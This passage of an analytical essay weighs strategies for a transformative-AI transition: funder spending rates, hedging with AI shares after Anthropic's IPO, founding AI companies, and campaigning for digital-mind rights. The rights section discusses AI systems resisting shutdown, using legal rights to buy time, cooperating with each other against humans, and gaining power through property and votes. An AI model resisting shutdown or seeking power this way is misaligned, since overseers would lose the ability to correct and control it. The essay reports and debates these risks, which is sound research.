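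He also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that gives the funder time to spend more. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the relative value of spending before the alarm depends on the units of money. Spending $1 billion before the alarm appears 5.6 times as productive as spending it afterwards if the amount is entered in millions, as 1,000, but equally productive if it is entered in billions, as 1.

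Cook replied that this mistake does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm. He planned to fix it in a future version by using the same power before and after the alarm and multiplying the later returns by a constant. He also defended the assumption of a single funder, arguing that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal and that their work probably has little effect on how AI companies behave.

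This answers the point about units, but Cook said he had not yet checked Trammell's other corrections. The defence of assuming a single funder is weaker, since people with the same goal can still disagree about when to spend, or wait for each other to pay. The model therefore gives good reasons to spend faster when AGI is near, but a donor should not rely on its exact percentages.

#### What has changed since 2022

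Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders were spending too slowly, at no more than about 3% of their capital a year. This figure describes 2021 and 2022 and should not be used to estimate today's spending. Of the $32.3 billion they counted as effective altruist money, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and was lost when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, weeks after they published their results.

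Forecasts have also changed since 2022, when the shortest case in the table was a median date of 2030, eight years away. The equal mix has a median near the end of 2034, which is about eight years from now. The column for the shortest case, which has the highest spending rates, is therefore now closest to a middle-of-the-road forecast. In the test case, the median is only two years away, sooner than any date the table covers.

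This does not mean every funder should now spend 25 to 35% a year. The model assumes constant returns to spending, but funders may soon be able to pay AI systems to do research, which is a reason to save some money until then. Much of the work also depends on computing power that donors do not control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power between faster development, safety research and serving customers during takeoff, and who should pay for the safety research.

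### A test for starting now

To decide whether to put an action off for a year, a planner can estimate three numbers. Let a be the chance that the delay makes the action too late because AI arrives first, given that it would otherwise have been in time. Let w be the chance that the opportunity closes for another reason during the year, and g the proportion by which waiting would improve the action, through better AI, more skilled people or better forecasts. Waiting is worthwhile if

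(1 − a) × (1 − w) × (1 + g) > 1

The lead time determines which year to use for *a*. An eight-year project started a year late is ready at the end of 2035 instead of 2034, so *a* is the chance that AI arrives during 2035. The table uses the equal mix, and its values for *w* are invented.

| Action | Ready if started now | a | w | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting officials use the best AI | End of 2027 | 10% | 5% | 18% |
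| US–China agreement to share the benefits of AI | End of 2034 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Rules for nanotechnology | Not needed until after AI arrives | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The rules for nanotechnology can wait, because AI will probably improve them by far more than the 1% needed to justify a delay. Work on the agreement should start now, even though it would not be ready for eight years, unless waiting a year would make it much better. Access for officials is a closer decision on the equal mix, since next year's models and security tools might make it 18% more useful. In the test case, a rises to 33% and waiting would be justified only if it made access 58% more useful, so the government should start now.

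## Worked case: founding or funding an AI company

Someone who wants AI to go well can found an AI company, or buy shares in one and give away the profits. Both choices bring the most money and influence if AI advances quickly, so their value depends on what money and influence can achieve in that world. It also depends on whether the money and influence arrive in time, and on how much the company speeds up the race to build more capable AI.

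### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means investing to have more money in scenarios where money does more good. Roth Tran (2017) built the first formal model of the strategy in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, may do best by holding more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares will probably rise, and the foundation will have more money when there are more smokers to help.

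In the model, a foundation first chooses its investments. A shock then changes both the amount of harmful activity and the value of the shares, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Hedging helps if an extra dollar does more good when there is more of the harmful activity. This can happen because the damage grows at an increasing rate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or because the foundation's work scales with the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

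The benefit of moving a dollar from an ordinary investment into the disliked industry is then

Benefit = average value of a dollar × difference in expected return + covariance between the value of a dollar and the difference in returns

Someone who invests only for profit ignores the covariance. Roth Tran concludes that if the covariance is positive, the foundation should invest more in the industry it dislikes than it would for profit alone.

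Suppose AI progress is fast with probability 0.3. A dollar in AI shares grows to $3 if progress is fast and stays at $1 if it is slow, while a dollar in a broad stock market fund grows to $1.60 in both cases, so the expected return is the same. If a dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares are worth 0.3 × 3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5, and the fund is worth 1.6 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 2.08. The difference of 0.42 is the covariance between the return on AI shares and the good a dollar does.

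These numbers are invented. A dollar may not do more good when AI progress is fast, because skilled people may then be scarcer than money. A donor who buys AI shares as a hedge therefore needs a plan for spending money quickly, for example on computing power for safety research.

### Dickens's estimate for AI

Roth Tran's result shows which way a donor should shift their investments, but not by how much. Michael Dickens, who modelled how fast donors should spend, extended the result in 2022 to estimate how much a donor should invest in a hedge, then applied the method to AI.

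He assumes that each extra dollar does less good than the last, and that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. With a typical degree of risk aversion, the donor tries to maximise the average of

Value = −(AI progress ÷ wealth)

The best possible value is zero, which occurs when the donor has enough money to remove all the harm. Doubling AI progress doubles the good an extra dollar does, while doubling the donor's wealth cuts that good to a quarter. Dickens also assumes that buying shares does not affect AI progress, and that share prices and AI progress both follow a log-normal distribution, a standard model for things that grow by a random percentage each year.

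The best holding, as a share of the donor's wealth, is then

Holding = correlation × volatility of AI progress ÷ (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly changes, or roughly how far a typical year differs from the average. The hedge consists of AI shares with the general movements of the stock market removed, and the correlation is between its return and AI progress. With a correlation of 0.3, volatilities of 14% for AI progress and 20% for the hedge, and a risk aversion of 2, the donor should put 0.3 × 0.14 ÷ (2 × 0.20) = 10.5% of their wealth into the hedge, on top of any AI shares they would hold for profit.

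The expected speed of AI progress does not appear in the formula. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive in 2028 has nothing to hedge, because hedging protects only against surprises.

#### Why he advises against it

Dickens had trouble finding a good hedge. Across 66 American industries between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged only 0.21, and 0.04 after he removed the effect of the whole market. Chip companies' shares had a 0.17 correlation with progress on AI benchmarks, barely above the 0.15 for large American companies in general. He doubted that any affordable hedge could have a correlation above 0.5. His estimates of the volatility of AI progress ranged from 4% to 20%, depending on whether he used industry revenue, benchmark scores or forecasts.

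Many donors also have a better use for their next dollar, because their existing investments are poorly diversified. Dickens compared AI shares with a global portfolio of stocks and bonds, using borrowed money to bring both to a volatility of 30%. On his assumptions, the global portfolio returns about 12% a year and the AI shares about 8%.

*When to diversify?*, by Jonathan Harris and a co-author, provides a simple way to compare this gap with the benefit of hedging. They call the benefit the mission-correlated return:

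Mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the good a dollar does × volatility of the investment

With Dickens's figures, this is about 0.3 × 14% × 30% = 1.3 percentage points a year, much less than the gap of four points. His full model is kinder to hedging, because it counts the benefit of adding something different to a portfolio that already contains a lot of global stocks and bonds. Even so, hedging beats the global portfolio only if the correlation is high enough:

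| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Even on optimistic assumptions, hedging lost to the portfolio Dickens prefers, which favours cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. It also lost when he changed the model so that a donor's wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. Overall, he thought it 70% likely that donors to AI safety should not put their next dollar into a hedge.

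#### How well the conclusion holds up

The comparison depends on donors being willing to borrow heavily to invest. By Dickens's own figures, someone who borrowed enough to hold American shares at 30% volatility would have lost 96% of their money between 1929 and 1932. Few charities would accept that risk, and he agrees that donors who cannot borrow should probably hedge.

His data are also old. In 2022, investors could buy AI mainly through companies such as Google, whose share prices depended on much else. Since Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, they have been able to buy shares in a company that does little except AI. Its share price may correlate better with AI progress, but share prices can fall while progress speeds up. In autumn 2026, METR's findings led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, yet Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*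 describes a sharp fall in AI shares around the world in November. One bad month proves little about the long-run correlation, but it shows that these prices also depend heavily on other factors, including interest rates, competition and the risk of regulation.

### What volatility costs

AI shares can leave a donor with less money even if their average yearly return is as good as the market's. A portfolio that gains 15% one year and loses 15% the next ends 2.25% down. One that gains 30% and then loses 30% ends 9% down.

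The geometric return is the steady yearly rate that would produce the same final amount. It is approximately

Geometric return = arithmetic return − volatility² ÷ 2

where the arithmetic return is the simple average of the yearly returns. Suppose the stock market has a geometric return of 5% and a volatility of 15%. Its arithmetic return is 5% + 1.125% = 6.125%. An AI portfolio with the same arithmetic return and a volatility of 30% has a geometric return of 6.125% − 4.5%, or about 1.6%. Over 20 years, $100 grows to about $265 at the market's rate and $138 at the AI portfolio's.

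The two portfolios have the same average outcome, because a few very good outcomes raise the average for AI shares. A small donor to a large cause can therefore largely ignore this cost, since their last dollar does as much good as their first. It matters more to a donor large enough to use up the best opportunities.

The cost is also much smaller for someone who puts only part of their money into AI. The table assumes a correlation of 0.6 between AI shares and the market, and a mission-correlated return of 1.3 points on the money in AI shares. Both columns are in percentage points of the whole portfolio per year.

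| Share of money in AI | Lost to volatility | Gained from hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 3.38 | 1.26 |

The benefit of holding 10 to 20% of a portfolio in AI outweighs the extra volatility, but putting everything into AI is a bad choice. *When to diversify?* similarly gives the example of a donor with fairly low risk aversion who cares only about AI risk and might reasonably hold 20% of their portfolio in AI shares. This differs less from Dickens's advice than it seems to, because he compares hedging with a better use of the next dollar, not with doing nothing. A donor could follow both by diversifying first and then adding a modest AI holding.

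### When other donors hold the same shares

*When to diversify?* warns most strongly that if many like-minded donors hold the same risky asset, they will all be rich or poor at the same time. Another dollar does less good when everyone is rich, since the others will already have funded the best projects. Harris and his co-author therefore advise most donors to hold investments that differ from those of the rest of the movement. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just shown the danger of relying on the same asset.

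AI safety donors now face the same problem with Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. That is about three and a half times all the effective altruist money that Cook and Corlouer counted in 2022. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the reported value of the staff's shares at $232 billion. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism.

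The case for hedging can reverse if other donors also have more money when AI is fast. In the earlier example, a dollar did twice as much good if AI was fast. Suppose that other donors have four times as much money in that case, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. A dollar then does half as much good if AI is fast as if AI is slow. The AI shares are worth 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.15, and the stock market fund is worth 1.6 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 1.36. An outside donor would do better to avoid AI shares and have money available if those shares crash.

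The exception is a donor who supports work that Anthropic's shareholders are unlikely to fund. People whose wealth depends on an AI company may hesitate to pay for campaigns to slow AI down, because a successful campaign could reduce the value of the shares they still hold. If so, these campaigns will stay short of money even when AI companies do well, and a donor who plans to fund them has a stronger reason to hedge.

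### Hedging and betting

Another common reason for buying AI shares is the belief that the market underestimates AI. Buying for this reason is a bet rather than a hedge, and it makes sense for anyone who believes this, even if they plan to spend the profits on a house. A hedge can be worth buying even if the market has priced AI correctly, because the extra money comes when it does more good.

A fairly small mispricing of AI shares can outweigh the benefits of hedging. Dickens found that, on assumptions unfavourable to hedging, AI shares would be a better choice than his global portfolio if they beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year. To be a better choice than his preferred portfolio, they would have to beat the market by 3 to 10 points.

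Todd's review of recent forecasts offers some support for the bet, since superforecasters greatly underestimated the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But investors may have expected more than the forecasters did, and the share price already reflects what investors expect. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* valued the company at around $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The shares will beat the market from there only if Anthropic does better than that price implies. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so the first buyers on the open market lost 21% in two days. Two days is far too short to test the bet, but the loss shows that investors can be right about AI and still pay too much for shares.

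A donor who is right about AI may still not make money they can use. Investors have to recognise the value of AI while there is still time to spend the money, and the donor has to be able to buy shares in the companies that succeed. Those companies also have to keep the profits, but most of the gains will go to their customers if competition drives down the price of AI.

### Shares that cannot be sold in time

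Founders and employees also often cannot sell their shares when they want to. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round and funds work on AI safety, has called this a big constraint on his giving. He says his policy of investing in start-ups and donating the proceeds does not work well if AI arrives very soon.

The IPO removes this problem only gradually. Mint reports that employees may sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first sale. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders wait longest. According to Gulf News, they cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, until November 2027. Lifland and colleagues think that, without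 a deliberate slowdown, expert-level AI is about as likely as not by the end of that year, so most of the founders' money may come too late to help prepare for it.

The amount is also uncertain. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' stock at the latest private price. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, about $150 billion when trading opened, and about $119 billion at the end of the second day.

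The founders also don't have to keep the pledge, which Canelakes (2026) calls *"Voluntary, revocable"* in her headline. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says that few technology executives have managed to give away all they intended.

A planner should therefore count much less than the full $112 billion. Suppose the founders have a 50% chance of keeping the pledge and would need until the end of 2028 to turn the money into useful work. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is 81% in the equal mix of forecasts and 50% in the test case. At the IPO price, the pledge is then worth about $45 billion in the equal mix and $28 billion in the test case. This assumes the money is useless if transformative AI arrives first, which is too pessimistic for causes such as global health but reasonable for work that has to be done before then.

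If a great deal of money will not arrive until 2027 and 2028, other donors who can sell their investments now have a reason to give sooner, while funding is scarcer.

### How founding differs from buying shares

A donor can buy shares in an afternoon, but a new company needs years to become important. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took more than five years to go public despite extraordinary success. A company founded in 2027 that grew equally fast would go public in about 2032. The chance that transformative AI arrives only after 2032 is 60% in the equal mix and 34% in the test case. The new company could have some influence before going public, but it would first need skilled researchers, a lot of computing power and a model good enough for rivals to notice.

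In return, founders decide whom to hire, what to build and when to hold back a product. Small shareholders decide almost nothing, and even a large investment does not always buy influence. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic.

Keeping control of an AI company can conflict with raising money for grants. The New Indian Express reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. A foundation in this position can sell shares to pay for grants, but each sale reduces its stake in the company it is supposed to oversee. Anthropic faces a similar choice with the 5% of its shares that it plans to put into a public benefit fund. Anthropic will own the fund and so decide where the money goes, which means outsiders can't count on the fund to support work that the company dislikes.

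Founders can also influence other companies. Amodei's call for a slowdown won support from Anthropic's rivals, which a critic with no company would have struggled to achieve.

A single company achieves less by acting alone. If founding Anthropic brought dangerous capabilities forward by a month (an invented figure), offsetting that would take about 12 delays of the two or three days that Lifland credits to its postponed training run. Amodei's proposed waiting period for the use of much more capable models would gain far more time. Someone who founds a company to gain influence should therefore aim mainly for rules that bind the whole industry.

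### The charge of speeding up the race

Critics of Anthropic argue that people worried about AI should never have helped create another frontier company. A new competitor trains more capable models, attracts investment and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. On this view, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, should have refused to fund Anthropic, and others who shared their concerns should have refused to work there.

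Tallinn accepts this criticism as fair but thinks his money made little difference. Well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising funds, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have invested instead, and the profits would have gone to them rather than to work on AI safety. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

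Tallinn's argument works well for investors but is weaker for founders. Investors' money is largely interchangeable, but few people could have founded Anthropic, and if they had stayed out, the company might not exist. The argument also limits the credit an investor can claim. If others would have funded the company anyway, the investor caused neither its safety research nor its effect on the race, but did change who receives the profits.

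Buying existing shares has even less effect on a company, because the money goes to the previous owner. It can still help the company a little by raising the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise more money. *When to diversify?* estimates in a footnote that a dollar invested in the average listed American company makes the company about three cents larger, with a smaller effect for the largest companies. Roth Tran reviewed studies of investors who boycotted companies in apartheid South Africa and found no consensus that the boycott had lowered share prices. In one model she cites, investors who care about the environment must account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting company to make it adopt cleaner technology. A donor with a few million dollars in Anthropic shares can treat the harm from helping the company grow as close to zero.

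Buying newly issued shares is different because the company gets the money. By Mint's figures, Anthropic itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in the IPO, raising about $79 billion before fees. But investors wanted several times as many shares as it offered, so any one buyer mostly took the place of another.

The charge is much harder to dismiss for Anthropic as a whole. Gulf News reports that the company raised $107 billion, including a private sale of shares, in the largest IPO on record. Some of this money would have gone to other AI companies, and one market analyst expected investors to sell other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. But some of it is probably new to AI. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up also suggests that the company is adding to the overall pace, although nobody knows how quickly its staff would have advanced AI at OpenAI or elsewhere.

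### The numbers behind the table

In the earlier comparison of four governance actions, the value of founding an AI company in each scenario comes from

Value = chance of having weight × value of having weight − harm from acceleration

A company has weight if its decisions or money can affect the outcome when transformative AI arrives. All the inputs are invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
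| Chance of having weight | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Value of having weight | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Harm from acceleration | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of founding the company | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Value if the harm is three times as large | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Even if the company succeeds in the early scenario, it has little time to use its position. In the late scenario, its early influence on rules and norms may have faded. The harm is smallest in the early scenario because a young company can do little to speed up its rivals in two years.

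Strictly, some of the harm belongs in the separate term for actions that change the scenarios' probabilities. Counting it within each scenario is simpler, and also covers harm that doesn't change the arrival date, such as rivals cutting back on safety tests to keep up.

With the equal mix, the harm reduces the company's expected value by 1.11, from 4.58 to 3.47. If the harm is three times as large, the expected value falls to about 1.2, far below the other three actions, which are each worth 3.4 or more. If the harm is a little over four times as large, founding the company does more harm than good.

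Much smaller changes would alter the ranking. If the harm is 16% lower, the company overtakes the campaign for digital minds and ranks first, and if it is 7% higher, the company comes last. Nobody can measure the harm anywhere near that precisely. A threefold error is quite possible, since people disagree about whether a new company brings transformative AI forward by days or by months. Someone who thinks faster progress is good would count the acceleration as a benefit.

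The chance of success matters about as much. Lowering it from 15% to 10% in the middle scenario cuts the total to about 2.4. Founders are likely to overestimate this chance. Anthropic is a poor guide to it because people remember the start-ups that succeeded, and because its founders began when there were fewer rivals and the leading models were much cheaper to train. A would-be founder should count how many of all the AI companies that started with similar people and money now have any influence over the leading developers.

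For a funder, the calculation also depends on whether other investors would have paid for the company anyway. If there is a 90% chance that they would have, the funder is responsible for only a tenth of the company's expected value, or about 0.35, and a tenth of the harm. Most of the remaining value comes from giving away the profits, so a funder should judge the investment mainly by how much it is likely to earn, what the money would pay for, and whether they can sell the shares in time to spend it.

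## Worked case: advocating rights for digital minds

Someone who campaigns for digital minds is trying to change the rules for every AI company, on behalf of beings that may not exist yet, whereas a founder mainly influences their own company. The campaign narrowly ranked first among the four actions compared under the equal mix of forecasts. Its value depends on when digital minds may exist, whether anyone would adopt good rules in time, and whether early rules might do harm.

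### What advocates ask for

The most modest demand is protection from mistreatment, such as a ban on making AI systems suffer needlessly. Some advocates want AI systems to have legal standing, so that they can own property, sign contracts and answer for harm in court. Others would limit or delay the creation of digital minds. Still others mainly want governments to design a legal framework in advance, even if it grants no rights at first.

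Some of these demands don't depend on AI being conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes an argument by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that legal standing could help hold advanced AI systems to account. A system with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing those resources might give it a reason to obey the law. The law already fines corporations, which are not conscious.

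### Where law and company practice stand

AI systems have no rights under American law, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills. Idaho's law covered AI almost by accident, since the debate was mainly about rights for animals and the environment. Newer bills target AI directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also bar them from being spouses.

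These bills are popular with legislators. Tennessee's passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2. Its Republican sponsor said he wanted to stop companies blaming AI for accidents, such as crashes by self-driving cars (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Democrat in Kentucky is planning a bill for much the same reason (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

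The laws change little today, but they prevent judges from later recognising AI systems as persons. Delaware may do the opposite. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), it is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, which would in practice give the agent some of a corporation's rights.

Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has taken AI welfare the most seriously. Since 2025, its model Claude has been able to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Singh (2026) reports in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that from 12 November 2026 the company also bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. The ban took effect only five weeks after it was announced, far faster than most legislation. But it exempts testing and research, and Anthropic can withdraw it at any time.

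Microsoft takes the opposite position. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman (2026) argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AI systems are not conscious, and that a system trained to think it might be conscious could become impossible to control. Other companies' positions are less clear. *Is AI conscious?* (2026), a summary of a BBC report, says that Meta tells its AI agent it is "becoming someone" but rejects the idea of machine consciousness.

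### When digital minds may exist

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports the most detailed forecasts, from a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. Participants estimated the probability that such a mind would exist by each of several dates.

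| Digital minds exist by | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |
| Ever | 73% |

The estimates may be too high, because people who think digital minds are plausible or important were more likely to be in the sample. Most participants had links to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities. The median for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, but only 15% among the forecasters. With only seven forecasters, the gap isn't conclusive, but it is a reason for caution. However, a survey of 582 AI researchers that Caviola and Saad cite found similar medians, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

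Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so these forecasts are much harder to check than forecasts of AI's abilities. They also predate the latest evidence of faster AI progress. Participants thought digital minds would probably come after AGI, partly because AGI would make them easier to create, so if AGI comes sooner than they expected, digital minds may too.

### How pace changes the work

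Digital minds could multiply quickly once the first one exists, because a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to run many copies of it. Caviola and Saad asked participants how long it would then take before all digital minds together could benefit or suffer as much as a given number of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten for a trillion. These estimates are conditional on the first digital mind using machine learning and arriving by 2040. Some participants expected growth to take centuries.

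Public opinion may move more slowly. Participants' median forecasts were that, ten years after the first digital mind, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights. If these forecasts are right, the public will still be divided when digital minds matter as much as a trillion people. Digital minds may also be unable to argue for their own rights. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher Will MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

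Slow progress leaves more time to study consciousness and pass laws, but opponents of AI rights can use that time as well. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of the state laws and bills it examined expires or requires a scientific review. Its claim that they close the question permanently is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal a law and the Nonhuman Rights Project is already challenging Utah's in court. But advocates in states that have passed such laws now have to get them repealed or struck down before they can pass their own.

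An early victory for advocates is just as vulnerable. If a rule takes effect in 2028 and digital minds arrive in 2045, it has to survive 17 years of elections, lobbying and changes in technology before it protects anyone.

### Whether to decide early

*How to Make the Future Better* argues for working out AI rights now because almost all future beings may be digital, and early decisions about them could last. People who benefit from owning AI systems will get used to it and resist change, and governments could use advanced AI to enforce today's laws indefinitely. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill adds that governments will probably soon give AI systems some rights, such as the ability to make contracts, for purely economic reasons. Those decisions could set a precedent even if nobody was thinking about the welfare of digital minds.

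*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, counts digital minds among the challenges that people cannot always leave to later AI systems. That is a reason to design institutions early, but it does not imply that today's chatbots should have rights. MacAskill says he does not know what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like.

Hoel and Aguirre object that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and, even if they were, would lack the unified, lasting experience that justifies personhood. Yet such systems could use property, contracts and companies to gain power. Copying makes the problem worse, because if AI systems could vote, a company could decide an election by running more copies than there were human voters.

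Rights could also make it harder to hold people responsible. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper on giving AI systems limited liability, as companies have. Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide a business among thousands of them, each with very little money. If one with $1,000 caused $1 million of damage, the victim could recover only $1,000. Many of the entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

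These objections are strongest against rights that give AI systems power. A ban on cruelty gives them no money or votes, and leaves their owners liable for any damage. In *Is AI conscious?*, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who supports AI welfare, makes a similar distinction. He sees few drawbacks to small precautions such as Anthropic's policy, but warns that wider rights could help companies gain political and economic power.

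A supporter of the slippery-slope argument could reply that societies have often protected a group from harm before granting it civil rights. But laws against animal cruelty have not led to voting rights for animals. Animals cannot argue for the vote, though, and an AI system may do so very persuasively.

#### Whether rights would prevent humans from switching AI off

Suleyman and other critics worry that a right to continued existence would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could allow a shutdown even if some future systems were legally persons, since courts often balance one party's rights against another's safety. The authorities could suspend a system, store its state so they could restart it, and review the case regularly. Permanently deleting it would be harder to justify.

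This answers the legal objection fairly well, but an off-switch also has to work in practice. Alexander and Simon suggest that AI systems with rights might cooperate more, because they would have less to fear from being switched off. That is plausible but untested, and a system with harmful goals might use its rights to gain time.

Encouraging AI systems to care about each other carries a related danger. Such concern might help them work together, but it could also lead them to cooperate against humans. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven settings and found that their behaviour often seemed to show concern for other AI systems. In one setting, some models supported another AI that expressed distress. The experiments cannot show whether the models' behaviour came from real concern.

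MacAskill accepts that giving AI systems too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control of them. The risk is greatest in the early scenario, when people have had the least time to learn how to control advanced AI. An advocate who expects advanced AI soon therefore has good reason to ask for protections first and leave property and voting rights until later.

### Rules that expire or depend on evidence

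One way to allow for what we don't yet know is to make the rules temporary. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless lawmakers renew them, and names AI rights as a case where this is especially useful. The Regulatory Review proposes the same for laws against AI personhood, which would lapse ten years after taking effect.

As an invented example, suppose a rule on digital minds is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and has a 70% chance of being right. A permanent rule has a 70% chance of surviving until it matters, whether it is right or wrong. A rule that needs renewal has a 60% chance of surviving if it is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Then

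Permanent rule = 0.7 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2.8

Temporary rule = 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

With these chances of survival, the temporary rule is better unless lawmakers are more than 83% sure that the rule is right, and few people can be that sure about digital minds.

A fixed expiry date works badly if AI advances quickly. A law passed in 2027 with a ten-year limit would expire in 2037, after transformative AI had arrived in both the early and the middle scenarios. Tying expiry or review to an event suits those scenarios better. The Regulatory Review suggests that legislators should have to reconsider the law if a body such as the US National Academies finds that scientific understanding of AI minds has changed substantially. MacAskill suggests that a law could end after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Either trigger could bring a review forward when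 progress speeds up, though a scientific body would still need time to reach a finding.

Some rights are also hard to take back. Lawmakers can let a ban on cruelty lapse, but AI systems that could vote might vote to renew their own rights, and those that had become rich could pay to campaign for renewal.

Delaying the creation of digital minds would also keep options open, and it appeals to some opponents of AI rights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Suleyman thinks nobody should build conscious AI. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want all AI development to stop until companies could remove it. Caviola and Saad's participants also leaned towards a moratorium until 2040, and only eight of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad.

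An advocate may therefore find more allies for a moratorium than for any right. But deciding which systems it covered would be hard, and enforcing it might mean slowing AI in general. It could also backfire, because computing power would keep growing and companies might create digital minds in much larger numbers as soon as the moratorium ended.

### Where the scores of 2, 5 and 3 come from

In the earlier comparison, the value of advocating rights for digital minds in each scenario comes from

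Value = chance that digital minds matter × chance that the rule is adopted in time × persistence × 10

Persistence is the chance that the rule still binds when it matters, and 10 is the value of a good rule that passes all three tests. All the inputs are invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds matter | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of adoption in time | 50% | 90% | 100% |
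| Persistence | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Value, rounded | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The chance that digital minds matter is lower in the late scenario because that scenario includes futures where AI never becomes transformative. Persistence is highest in the middle scenario because a rule rushed through before 2029 may be badly made, and a rule adopted long before it is needed has more time to be weakened or replaced.

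The survey gives some support to the first row. The row's average, weighted by the equal mix, is 72%, almost the same as the 73% chance participants gave that digital minds will ever exist. Both figures may be too high, given who took part.

The evidence supports the second row least. It is hard to believe that a law has a 50% chance of adoption before 2029 when state legislatures are passing bans almost unanimously, and nobody can justify 100% in any scenario. Company policies can change much faster, but they are easier to withdraw, so anyone who uses them to defend the second row would have to lower the third.

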